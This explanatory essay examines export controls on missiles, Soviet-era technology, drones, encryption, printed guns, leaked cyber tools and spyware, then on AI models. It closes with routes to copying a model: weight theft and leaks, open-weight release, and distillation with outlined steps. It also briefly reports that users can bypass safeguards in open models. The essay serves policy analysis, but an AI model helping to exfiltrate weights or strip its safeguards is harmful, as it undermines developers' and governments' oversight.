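Suppliers have cooperated much better on shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. One person can carry such a missile and bring down an airliner with it. About twenty countries have made them, and total production since the late 1960s is commonly estimated at around a million. According to the US State Department, these missiles have hit some 40 civilian aircraft since the 1970s, causing about 28 crashes and more than 800 deaths.

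In November 2002 attackers fired two old Soviet-designed missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya, with 271 people on board. Both missed. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime for conventional arms, already had common rules for exporting these weapons, and in December 2003 they made the rules far more detailed. Members sell only to governments or their authorised agents. The buyer must promise not to pass the missiles on without the seller's consent. Before approving a sale, the seller also considers whether the buyer will store missiles apart from their firing mechanisms, check the stock every month and report any losses.

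Producers have reasons to support this agreement. Selling such missiles earns little compared with selling fighter aircraft, and every producer has airliners that a stray missile could hit. Russia and the United States both accepted the rules, though they have armed opposite sides in many wars. The main gaps are China and Iran, which are outside the arrangement. Iran has developed its own missiles and supplies armed groups.

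Export rules apply only to new sales, so the United States also paid other countries to destroy old stocks. Between 2003 and 2011 this programme eliminated more than 32,500 missiles in over 30 countries. That is only about 3 percent of all such missiles ever made, but the programme concentrated on surplus and badly guarded stocks, which thieves and corrupt officers were most likely to steal from.

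Libya had not joined in. American officials estimated that Muammar Gaddafi's government had acquired about 20,000 of these missiles over the decades, most of them old Soviet types. When his forces collapsed in 2011, the depots were left open to looters. By early 2012 American and Libyan teams had accounted for roughly 5,000 missiles and components. NATO bombing had destroyed an unknown number of the others, and militias kept many. UN investigators later traced Libyan missiles to Mali, Chad, Tunisia and Lebanon.

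Even so, no investigator has publicly linked a Libyan missile to the loss of an airliner. The missiles' age is probably one reason. Each launcher needs a small single-use battery, which in some models also cools the seeker. These batteries deteriorate in storage, so a militia can own hundreds of missiles but be able to fire only a few. Most of the 800 deaths happened before 2003, as one would expect if the controls worked, but several of the wars that caused them had also ended by then.

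Governments can undo these controls by arming a group themselves. In the 1980s the United States gave Afghan fighters more than 2,000 Stinger missiles, then spent tens of millions of dollars trying to buy back the unused ones. Hundreds were still missing in the mid-1990s.

### COCOM and the doubts of the CIA

COCOM, the Western committee that controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, had unusually favourable conditions. Its members feared the same adversary, and most relied on American protection. Yet James Noren, a CIA economist, wrote in 2001 that the agency had been "consistently bearish" about the controls. In *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, Merton reports that Noren gave two reasons. The United States often failed to get its allies to adopt the same controls, and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc.

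In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind the American one. It judged that export controls were only "possibly" a factor and mostly blamed Soviet production and management. For example, a 1975 survey found that 85 percent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand with tracing paper, years after Xerox had sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers.

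Soviet government records suggest that the country got around Western export controls on a large scale. *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, from the National Academies, discusses documents on Soviet acquisition of Western technology that a KGB officer codenamed Farewell gave France in 1981. Between 1976 and 1980 the Soviet programme met more than 3,500 requests from industrial ministries for specific equipment or documents, about half of all the requests. About 70 percent of the items it obtained were under Western export controls. That share was apparently much the same in the next five years, although the West had tightened its rules. The steady share gives no sign that tighter rules made controlled goods harder to get, but the total could still have fallen, and the officials who wrote these reports had an interest in exaggerating their success.

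Richard Mueller, a West German smuggler, reportedly had more than 75 front companies at one point. In 1983 he bought seven advanced American computers for the Soviet Union through firms in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment, but some of it got through.

According to Merton, the best indirect evidence that the controls had an effect is how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against them. A government would not lobby against rules that did it no harm, but the lobbying is weak evidence of how much harm they did. The damage from the Toshiba sale is also hard to measure. The machine tools cost $17 million, and Americans estimated the damage at $30 billion, but that figure depended mostly on the claim that the United States would have to replace its entire fleet of nuclear submarines.

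The National Academies panel also thought that acquiring Western technology might have kept the Soviet Union behind, or even widened the gap, because it made Soviet industry depend on designs already out of date. If that is right, a complete embargo might have pushed the Soviet Union to innovate more, though its planned economy would probably have responded poorly to that pressure.

### Innovation by those denied

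The United States refused to give Australia, a friendly country, electronic equipment to protect its fighter aircraft by detecting and jamming enemy radars and missiles. Australia then spent many years developing its own, with some success, according to Hall and Wylie (2010), in *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology*. The United States eventually granted access to its technology, and in 2009 Australia abandoned its own research on such equipment for fast jets. Hall and Wylie suggest that a home-grown programme can put pressure on a supplier to relent, but they say that cause and effect in this case are still debated. They also warn that such programmes are expensive and may fail. A small country may benefit more from making a credible start on a substitute, if that persuades the supplier to relent, than from the substitute itself.

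Controls can also strengthen competitors in third countries. In 1999 the United States tightened its rules on satellite exports to keep the technology from China. Merton reports that the American share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005, and that European firms benefited. The rules probably caused much of the decline, but the comparison starts four years before they took effect, so some of it may have come earlier.

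*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence. It examines an American rule of June 2007 that required exporters to get a licence for certain dual-use goods if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China. The government had planned to cover 77 types of physical product but dropped 18 after a review, leaving 59. The controlled goods included semiconductors, long before the American chip controls of the 2020s.

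The economists compared Chinese firms that had imported controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only dropped products. If research spending rose by 70 percent in the first group and 20 percent in the second, they would attribute the 50-percentage-point difference to the rule. The main sample covers 10,382 manufacturers with annual revenue above 5 million yuan (about $600,000 in 2000) from 2000 to 2013, excluding 2010.

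Other suppliers did not make up for the lost American goods. The affected firms' imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, and their imports of them from all countries together fell by 55.4 percent. If European or Japanese sellers had filled the gap, the second figure would have been close to zero. This is partly because officials considered, among other things, whether China could get a product elsewhere when deciding what to drop from the control list, so they tended to keep goods in which the United States had a strong position. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a government controls something that many countries sell.

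The affected firms also did more research. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with two stricter methods. One pairs each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one. The other, synthetic difference-in-differences, weights the comparison firms so that their record before 2007 tracks that of the affected firms.

| Outcome at affected firms | Main estimate | Significant with paired firms? | Significant with weighted firms? |
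|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | +49.1% | No | Yes |
| All patent applications | +41.3% | Yes | No |
| Patent applications related to controlled products | +65.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% | Yes | No |
| Active inventors | +30.4% | Yes | Yes |

The rise in patents related to the controlled products is the best-supported result. The rise in R&D spending is less certain than it appears from the headline figure. The weighted method also uses a much smaller sample, because it includes only firms with complete records, and the smaller sample alone would make some results statistically insignificant.

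Chinese companies that supplied the affected firms with the same kinds of product responded even more strongly. Their related patent applications rose by 361 percent, but this was an increase of only 0.07 applications per firm per year, from a base of about 0.02. The economists had to identify these suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule. Some of them may have entered the business because of the controls, which would be an important effect in itself but would make the comparison less reliable.

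Patents are an imperfect measure of progress, because a firm can patent improvements to a part and still be unable to make it well. Chinese authorities also later granted more patents, so weak applications cannot explain the whole effect. But Liu and colleagues do not know whether the research led to lasting gains in productivity, and the affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 percent relative to the others. The rule seems to have hurt Chinese manufacturers a little at first while giving them a reason to become competitors. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how long they take to succeed, and the data stop after six years.

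### China as the supplier in control

Other countries depend on China for small drones. According to Tollast's *Drones* (2025), a RUSI study based on interviews with 18 specialists, China supplies about 80 percent of the world market for multirotor drones, including components. It also produces around 90 percent of the world's neodymium, a metal used in the strong, light magnets of drone motors. Because China is a single supplier, it can use its position without another country's agreement, unlike the United States and Israel when they dominated the market for military drones.

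China officially bans exports of drones for military use and restated the ban in June and December 2024, but it has applied its rules selectively. Tollast reports that China withheld batteries from the American drone maker Skydio in December 2024, pressed Chinese companies to restrict sales to Ukraine, and has since limited or closely examined Ukraine's access to magnets. Meanwhile, the flow of parts to Russia has grown.

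He reports that direct drone shipments from China to Russia were worth $14.5 million in six months, 72 times the value of those to Ukraine. He dates this to the first half of 2024, but the newspaper article he cites appeared in September 2023, so the figures probably describe the first half of 2023. They also omit purchases through other countries, which both sides relied on. In October 2023 Ukraine's prime minister claimed that his country was buying 60 percent of the output of DJI, the largest Chinese drone maker. That claim, from a politician at war, is hard to believe, but Ukraine was clearly getting far more drones than China shipped to it directly.

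The restrictions made drones more expensive and harder for Ukraine to obtain but did not stop its production. Some components had reportedly tripled in price by early 2024. Ukrainian buyers of fibre-optic cable, which lets pilots steer drones despite radio jamming, said Russians had outbid them even after a Chinese seller had accepted their offer. In 2023, Ukraine still assembled about 600,000 first-person-view drones, small craft that pilots fly by live video, and it planned to procure 4.5 million in 2025.

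Ukraine also began to make more parts itself, including thermal cameras and flight controllers, the circuit boards that steer a drone. Many of the controllers still contain chips probably made in China, and one Ukrainian camera has a resolution of only 256 by 192 pixels. Russia has had less need to replace Chinese parts. Its companies advertise drones as Russian-made although the motors carry Chinese brand names, and its larger Shahed-type drones use Chinese engines. These parts are cheap, but Russia would be in serious trouble if China stopped supplying them.

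Motors are easy to make, and hobbyists can wind them by hand. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that it is hard to make 10,000 identical ones at an acceptable cost, which Chinese manufacturers have spent 30 years learning to do. Magnets are the harder problem, because a new supplier needs mines, refineries and environmental permits. One expert said a buyer could specify non-Chinese magnets, but at ten times the cost. That is affordable for an army that needs a few thousand reconnaissance drones, but probably not for one that uses up hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

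China's pressure is already attracting new producers. The Australian firm Rotor Lab has begun supplying motors to an American company, and Tollast expected Europe to make 2,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2025, with the first orders going to carmakers. Liu and colleagues cite research by Alfaro and others finding that China's 2010 cuts to its rare-earth export quotas also led to new supply and innovation elsewhere. Yet fifteen years later China still dominates the trade. Once cheap Chinese metal was available again, most buyers had little reason to keep paying for an alternative, much as Australia gave up its own jammers when it could get American technology. A supplier that restricts exports only occasionally may therefore keep its monopoly longer than one that cuts its customers off completely.

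## Controlling designs and code: encryption, gun files and leaked cyber tools

Drone factories use up magnets every day, so China can put pressure on them whenever it chooses, but someone who has downloaded a computer program needs no further deliveries. They can also make identical copies for almost nothing and give them away while keeping their own.

Copying a program also takes less skill than copying a machine. Soviet engineers had to rework parts of the B-29 to suit metric sheet metal, but a person can copy a program without understanding it, because the computer follows the instructions. Nor can the producer take a program back. A government that stops selling a missile can at least cut off the spare parts, but once strangers have a file, nobody knows how many copies exist or who holds them.

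### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. On a computer, the key is a string of bits (ones and zeros). An eavesdropper can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as many.

After the Second World War, governments and armed forces bought nearly all encryption equipment, and American law classed it as a munition. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), the export controls of the 1990s were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read fewer messages in the long run, so it would be unfair to judge the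 policy by whether it contained encryption forever.

In the 1970s, IBM and several academics, including Whitfield Diffie, developed strong encryption for civilian use. Diffie and Landau, who both opposed controls on encryption, describe in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) how the government tried to gain the same legal control over this research that it claimed over atomic secrets. The attempt failed, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, still advised on what American companies could sell abroad.

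From 1992, companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its encryption keys were at most 40 bits long. The National Research Council found no analysis behind that number and thought it was probably a political compromise. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996 a student at MIT did the same in eight days with one $83,000 machine. That machine would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found one in under three days with a purpose-built computer that cost less than $250,000.

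### Zimmermann and Bernstein

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It appeared on the internet in 1991. Federal prosecutors began investigating him in 1993 for exporting a munition without a licence, which could have meant 51 months in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted*. Zimmermann said other people had put the program online.

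Prosecutors dropped the case against Zimmermann in January 1996 without giving a reason. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* reported that one of them warned that the law had not changed and that anyone planning to put encryption online should ask the State Department first. By then PGP was available worldwide, and a conviction would have punished Zimmermann without removing any copies. MIT Press had also published the program's human-readable source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily turn back into a file, and the government did not challenge its publication.

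Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission before publishing an encryption method he called Snuffle. The department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to export his academic paper, his source code or his instructions in English. After he sued, the department said that the paper was exempt. Later Commerce Department rules let people send source code abroad on paper without a licence but required one for the same code on a floppy disk.

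In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that encryption source code was a form of expression. It found the licensing rules to be an unconstitutional prior restraint (a restriction on speech before publication) because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds and applicants could not appeal to a court. But the court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The lower court's order against the rules had been on hold during the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

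Courts disagreed about such challenges. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001) explains that the outcome generally depended on whether a court saw the code mainly as expression or as a working tool. Source code is both, since a mathematician can read it to learn a method and a computer can translate it into a program that carries it out.

### Foreign products and the American retreat

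Critics of the controls often cited the number of foreign encryption products. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used methods stronger than the 56-bit American standard. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. Some of the increase may have come from the researchers searching harder.

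A count of products also does not show how many people used them. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or email program. The National Research Council reported that very few foreign companies sold products with encryption built in, and a government study in January 1996 found no foreign general-purpose software that included it. A determined buyer could therefore get strong encryption abroad while most office workers still had none.

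The controls helped some foreign firms. Hoffman and colleagues cite a government advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years, Brokat held 50 percent of the European internet banking market, although encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. It became insolvent in 2001.

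The government relaxed the controls in stages:

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | The Commerce Department takes over commercial encryption; companies may export 56-bit products if they promise to develop a way for authorities to recover keys |
| 1998 | Companies may export 56-bit products to most countries without that promise |
| January 2000 | Companies may export products with keys of any length to most non-government buyers after a technical review |
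| October 2000 | Exports to 23 countries, including EU members, become easier still, even for government buyers |

Diffie and Landau attribute the retreat partly to the internet, which made businesses want encryption and made code harder to control. Programmers around the world were also writing software together and publishing the source code, so there was often no single company to regulate. European governments became less cooperative after reports that American intelligence was intercepting commercial communications. The US military wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and needed that software to be secure. Congress was also moving towards a law that would have forced similar changes.

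The government kept some control. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) says the government still reviewed products before sale, required reports on exports, and could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. These rules were much easier to enforce, since a company selling a telephone network to a foreign ministry knows who its customer is.

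### What the encryption controls achieved

The National Research Council concluded that the controls on encryption had "a nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide." American companies dominated the software market, and foreign companies had not supplied the encryption that American ones could not export. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, say it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. For most of that time, encryption needed specialised equipment or expensive computers, and few civilians wanted it.

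Encryption was also rare inside the United States, where people could legally use any kind. But Diffie and Landau argue that the export rules reduced its use there too, so the American market is a poor guide to how many people abroad would have used it without controls. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and maintaining a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive. Some companies did so anyway, such as Netscape with its browser, but others left strong encryption out altogether.

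Major powers designed their own ciphers, so the controls did little to help the NSA read their most secret messages. The controls helped more with sorting through ordinary traffic, as long as most people did not bother with encryption. An interception system has a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. If hardly anyone uses encryption, an encrypted message stands out and the system can record it. If most people use it, even weak encryption can fill the system's storage with messages that nobody has time to break.

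The export controls on encryption harmed some Americans. The National Research Council heard of a multinational company with a customer-support site in China where intruders broke in and apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the rules had made it hard to install there because a Chinese company owned the site. The controls also interfered with Kerberos, a program for checking the identity of computer users. To avoid breaking the export rules, most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all of its encryption code, including the part it needed for identity checks.

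The weakened versions lasted much longer than the rules. Website owners had set up their servers to accept export-grade encryption from foreign browsers, and many never turned it off. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker could trick a modern browser and such a server into using this weak encryption, then read the connection. At first 8.4 percent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable, fifteen years after the United States had stopped requiring weak keys. That figure does not show how many attackers used the method. Careless maintenance and a flaw in the protocol, the set of rules for setting up a secure connection, also made the attack possible, but without the export rules there would have been no weak option to exploit.

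Controls on encryption are relatively easy to argue against, because encryption mainly protects people and has enormous commercial value. It is harder to argue against controls on gun designs and hacking tools, which governments have much better reasons to keep from spreading.

### Printed guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by the law student Cody Wilson, published files for making a pistol mostly from 3D-printed parts. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take them down, saying that posting them where foreigners could download them might count as exporting munitions data without a license. Wilson complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

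Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing, as Bernstein had, that the rules restricted free speech. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the rules while the case continued. It reasoned that files posted during the case would stay available even if the government won, whereas the group would suffer only a temporary delay if it won. This reasoning makes sense for unpublished designs but does little to justify a ban on files already circulating.

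The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let Defense Distributed publish its gun files. Several states sued to prevent this, and a federal judge blocked the permission to publish within days of the files going back online. In a later order, he rejected the argument that the ban was pointless because people could find the files elsewhere. His reasoning was plausible, because a well-known website reaches people who would never search for an obscure one. But Defense Distributed soon began selling the files directly to American customers, which the order did not forbid.

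In 2020 the government moved most such files to the Commerce Department's control list. These rules took effect in 2021 after more litigation, and they still require a licence to post certain ready-to-use gun files online. They bind publishers the government can identify and reach, but anonymous designers and foreign websites have continued to release new designs.

A downloaded file does not guarantee a useful gun. In 2019 an attacker in Halle, Germany, killed two people using homemade weapons, some with printed parts. His guns jammed repeatedly, which probably saved lives. Resistance fighters in Myanmar used printed guns after the 2021 military coup but generally preferred factory-made ones when they could get them. Printed guns have improved, however. Police said the pistol they found on the man arrested for killing the American insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024 was partly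 printed.

Printers also do not make ammunition. In countries such as Britain and Japan, which tightly restrict its sale, someone with a printed gun still has to find a supplier. Ammunition is far easier to buy in the United States, where regulators have turned to other physical goods. A 2022 federal rule treats some kits of gun parts as firearms, so sellers must put serial numbers on them and run background checks on buyers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2025.

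### EternalBlue

A hacking tool can leak even when its producer has strong reasons to keep it secret. EternalBlue was an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software to break into computers. The NSA built it to attack Microsoft Windows and reportedly used it for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers somehow obtained it, along with other NSA tools, and published it on 14 April 2017.

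Four weeks later, on 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, which locked users' files for ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program that also used EternalBlue. It entered through Ukrainian accounting software but spread to companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Russia and North Korea had capable hackers, but the leak saved them the work of finding this flaw and building a reliable tool to exploit it.

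Secrecy may have failed before the leak. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used related NSA tools by March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an American attack, in which case the NSA exposed them by using them.

Unlike a rifle, an exploit can stop working when its targets update their software. The NSA had warned Microsoft about the flaw that EternalBlue used, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, 59 days before WannaCry. Computers with the fix were safe from EternalBlue, although NotPetya could still reach some of them with stolen passwords. Many organisations had not installed the fix, and users of some older versions of Windows did not get a free one until after WannaCry began. Even so, the fix limited the exploit's use more than any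 attempt to remove it from the internet could have. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for similar investment in defences against the misuse of AI.

### Spyware and the firms that sell it

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added rules on "intrusion software", which evades a device's defences to extract data or take control. Researchers had found European spyware on the devices of activists in countries such as Bahrain. The rules covered the systems that customers use to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

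Many computer security experts thought even this was too broad. When the United States proposed its version in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Researchers who find a flaw often have to send a working demonstration to a software company in another country, and they feared needing a licence each time. Delaying these reports would have left more computers open to attack. The United States withdrew the proposal and negotiated exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks, which Wassenaar adopted in 2017. The American rule took effect in March 2022.

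Licensing has had some effect on sellers. Italy revoked the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team in 2016. In 2023, after the FinFisher group had collapsed, German prosecutors charged four of its former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But the effect of licensing depends on how strict the issuing government is. Israel's defence ministry approved exports of NSO Group's phone spyware, Pegasus, to governments whose opponents and critical journalists later found it on their phones.

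More recent measures target the companies, their owners and their customers. The United States restricted American exports to NSO in 2021, and in 2023 it barred its own agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had misused. In 2024 it imposed sanctions on people and companies behind another supplier, Intellexa. In 2025 WhatsApp won a court order requiring NSO to stop targeting its users.

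These measures can work better than a ban on code because spyware customers need continuing help. Apple and Google keep fixing the flaws that spyware relies on, so the seller has to find new ones and update its product. The seller may also run the servers that collect stolen data. If sanctions drive away its banks, engineers or hosting companies, spyware that a government has already bought may soon stop working on new phones. But a company can reopen under another name, and its engineers can take their knowledge to a competitor. Governments can also lift sanctions, as the US Treasury did in December 2025 for three people linked to Intellexa.

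### When controlling information can work

Controls on information work best before anyone outside the producer has it. The NSA kept EternalBlue secret and was able to use it for years, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission asked other countries to keep centrifuge research secret only after it had released Zippe's reports. But secrecy has to hold against spies, thieves and employees, and one failure may end it. A producer that plans to publish can first warn those at risk, much as the NSA warned Microsoft once it feared a leak.

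After a design or code is released, a government can still restrict whatever else people need to use it. In 1979 the United States obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case when a newspaper printed similar information. The magazine published the article, but its readers still lacked the plutonium or enriched uranium needed to build a bomb. Countries that restrict ammunition can limit the use of printed guns in the same way, though far less reliably, because smuggling cartridges is much easier than enriching uranium.

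A producer has a similar advantage when users depend on a continuing service, and an AI company keeps that advantage as long as nobody steals or releases its model weights. Zimmermann had no such advantage with PGP, because it ran on an ordinary personal computer and its users never had to contact him again.

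## How the capabilities of AI models are copied

EternalBlue exploited particular flaws in Windows and lost much of its value once Microsoft released a fix. The most capable AI models are more general, because they can help a user find new flaws and write programs to exploit them. A bank can use the same models to repair its own software, which makes them dual-use goods.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the US Commerce Department put export controls on two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 to keep them from foreigners, and their American maker, Anthropic, then shut off access for everyone. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) describes a letter in which House members of both parties asked the government to explain the controls. The government soon reversed the decision (Thorbecke, *US panic is missing the point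 on Chinese AI*, 2026).

*The AI security landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the cyber abilities of models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a credible risk to critical infrastructure, though in line with a long-running trend. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, reports documented use by the Chinese state of two of the country's commercial models, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

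### Four routes to a copy

Someone can copy an AI model's capabilities by stealing its weights, downloading weights that the developer has released, training another model on its outputs (distillation), or building a similar model from published methods.

| Route | What the copier gets | Main cost | What the copier still lacks | Closest weapons case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The whole model | Getting the file, then chips to run it | The skill and data to train the next model | EternalBlue |
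| Open-weight release | The whole model, with the developer's permission | Chips to run it | The skill and data to train the next model | Files for printed guns |
| Distillation | Selected skills | Access to the stronger model, skilled staff and chips for training | The stronger model's weights, and skills the copier did not ask about | Hacking tools reconstructed from an attack |
| Independent rebuilding | A new model and the skill to train more | Often hundreds of millions of dollars | Nothing essential, but it may arrive late | The gas centrifuge |

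### Stolen and leaked weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable hard drive. Running it requires a server with several specialised chips. Such a server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a thief can rent one.

In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within a week people had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms, according to *AI governance challenges part 3* by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's computers, so developers have to worry about the people they trust with the weights as well as hackers.

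Gilli and Gilli argue that complexity slowed China's copying of stealth fighters. A large AI model has far more interacting parts than an aircraft, and no engineer can explain what most of its weights do. Anyone who had to work out each weight would fail, but this complexity does not protect the weights file, because a thief can copy it without understanding the model.

The skill of training a model is complex and hard to copy from stolen weights, which do not include the training data, the record of failed experiments or the judgement of the engineers who ran them. A thief can adjust the stolen model but may soon fall behind, like the Soviet engineers who copied an early Sidewinder missile.

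EternalBlue is still the closest comparison to a stolen model, since it was also a finished tool that others could use at once. A stolen model would probably stay useful longer, because it could look for new flaws and no single fix would disable it.

### Open-weight release

Some developers give their model files away. According to Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* (August 2025), they spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing these models and earn nothing directly from them. They hope to sell other services to people who get used to the free model. Chinese officials also encourage open development as a fallback in case the United States cuts off access to its technology.

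The recipients can be companies outside the AI industry. The same article describes a Singapore bank that had built around 30 internal tools with open models, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Google's Gemma. The available models have also become much better. In June 2026 Axios reported that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, alongside GPT-5.5, and that GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much.

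Users can change an open-weight model as well as run it. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 on training LLaMA to follow instructions, using text from an OpenAI model. They took the resulting model, Alpaca, offline because of safety concerns, but the steps for making it stayed public. According to CFG, researchers have also shown that users can bypass the safeguards in open models.

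CFG compares the risk to that of 3D-printed guns. But a downloaded model is identical to the one the developer released, while a printed gun is usually worse than a factory-made one. Someone with a few AI chips can also use them for years, whereas a gun owner has to keep finding ammunition.

### How distillation works

In distillation, developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model they train on its answers the student. The main steps are:

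1. Choose a student that can already handle language. It may be the copier's own model or an open-weight one.
2. Gather questions and tasks that exercise the skills the copier wants.
3. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them.
4. Discard wrong or badly written answers.
5. Adjust the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce the answers that remain.

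The last step works on one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1 and about 0.2 when *p* is 0.8. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the total penalty over all the saved answers.

*Distillation* originally referred only to training a student model to match all the probabilities that a teacher model gives to possible next tokens. A teacher might give "Canberra" a 90 percent chance of coming next and "Sydney" 8 percent, but a paying customer normally sees only the word "Canberra". Nathan Lambert, who helps build the American open model Olmo, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies do not reveal enough for outsiders to use the original method.

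*DistillGuard* (2026) points out that the cruder method needs no knowledge of the teacher's design and works with standard software. The paper also mentions that in 2024 researchers recovered one component of some commercial models by sending them carefully chosen queries, but this component was only a small part of each model.

A project to copy a model's capabilities can be small. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train a version of Qwen, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times in November 2026. They could reuse the saved answers without going back to OpenAI.

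### What the student learns

Early imitations of AI models seemed more capable than they were. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes small models trained on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations. Paid raters judged about 70 percent of the best imitation's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But training on general conversations did not improve the models' scores on tests of knowledge, coding or problem-solving. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style, and the raters often missed their mistakes. Iran's copy of the RQ-170 drone had a similar weakness, since it matched little more than the original's shape.

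Narrow copying worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the student on about 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in one test of factual knowledge, its score came close to ChatGPT's, which shows why copiers usually aim at chosen skills. Starting with a larger model helped more than adding imitation data. The experiment does not show how well distillation works now, because today's students start from much stronger models and developers collect far more data.

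Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated skills from facts in a more recent experiment. They invented 25 "facts", each a table of random digits that a model could learn only by memorising. They taught their student models 20 of the tables and how to use them in simple chains of steps. One teacher model had also learned the other five tables, and another had learned to solve branching problems, in which a model must work out two results separately and then combine them.

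The student models learned the extra skill but few of the extra facts. Students of the teacher with the extra skill solved 79 percent of branching problems with structures they had never seen, compared with less than 1 percent for a control group. Students of the teacher with the extra facts correctly answered only 13 percent of simple questions about those facts.

This difference came largely from how the training measured the student's errors. Tang and Yang used the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *P*ₛ log(*P*ₛ/*P*ₜ), where *P*ₛ and *P*ₜ are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to each possible next token. It weights each token by the student's probability, so training does little to make a correct answer more likely if the student rarely gives it. Switching to the forward version, Σ *P*ₜ log(*P*ₜ/*P*ₛ), which weights by the teacher's probability, restored much of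 the transfer of facts.

Training on a teacher's written answers approximates the forward version, so outsiders can copy facts as well as skills, but mostly the facts they ask about. Tang and Yang used small models, mainly on artificial tasks, and had access to the teachers' probabilities, so their percentages are a poor guide to what a Chinese company can copy from Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

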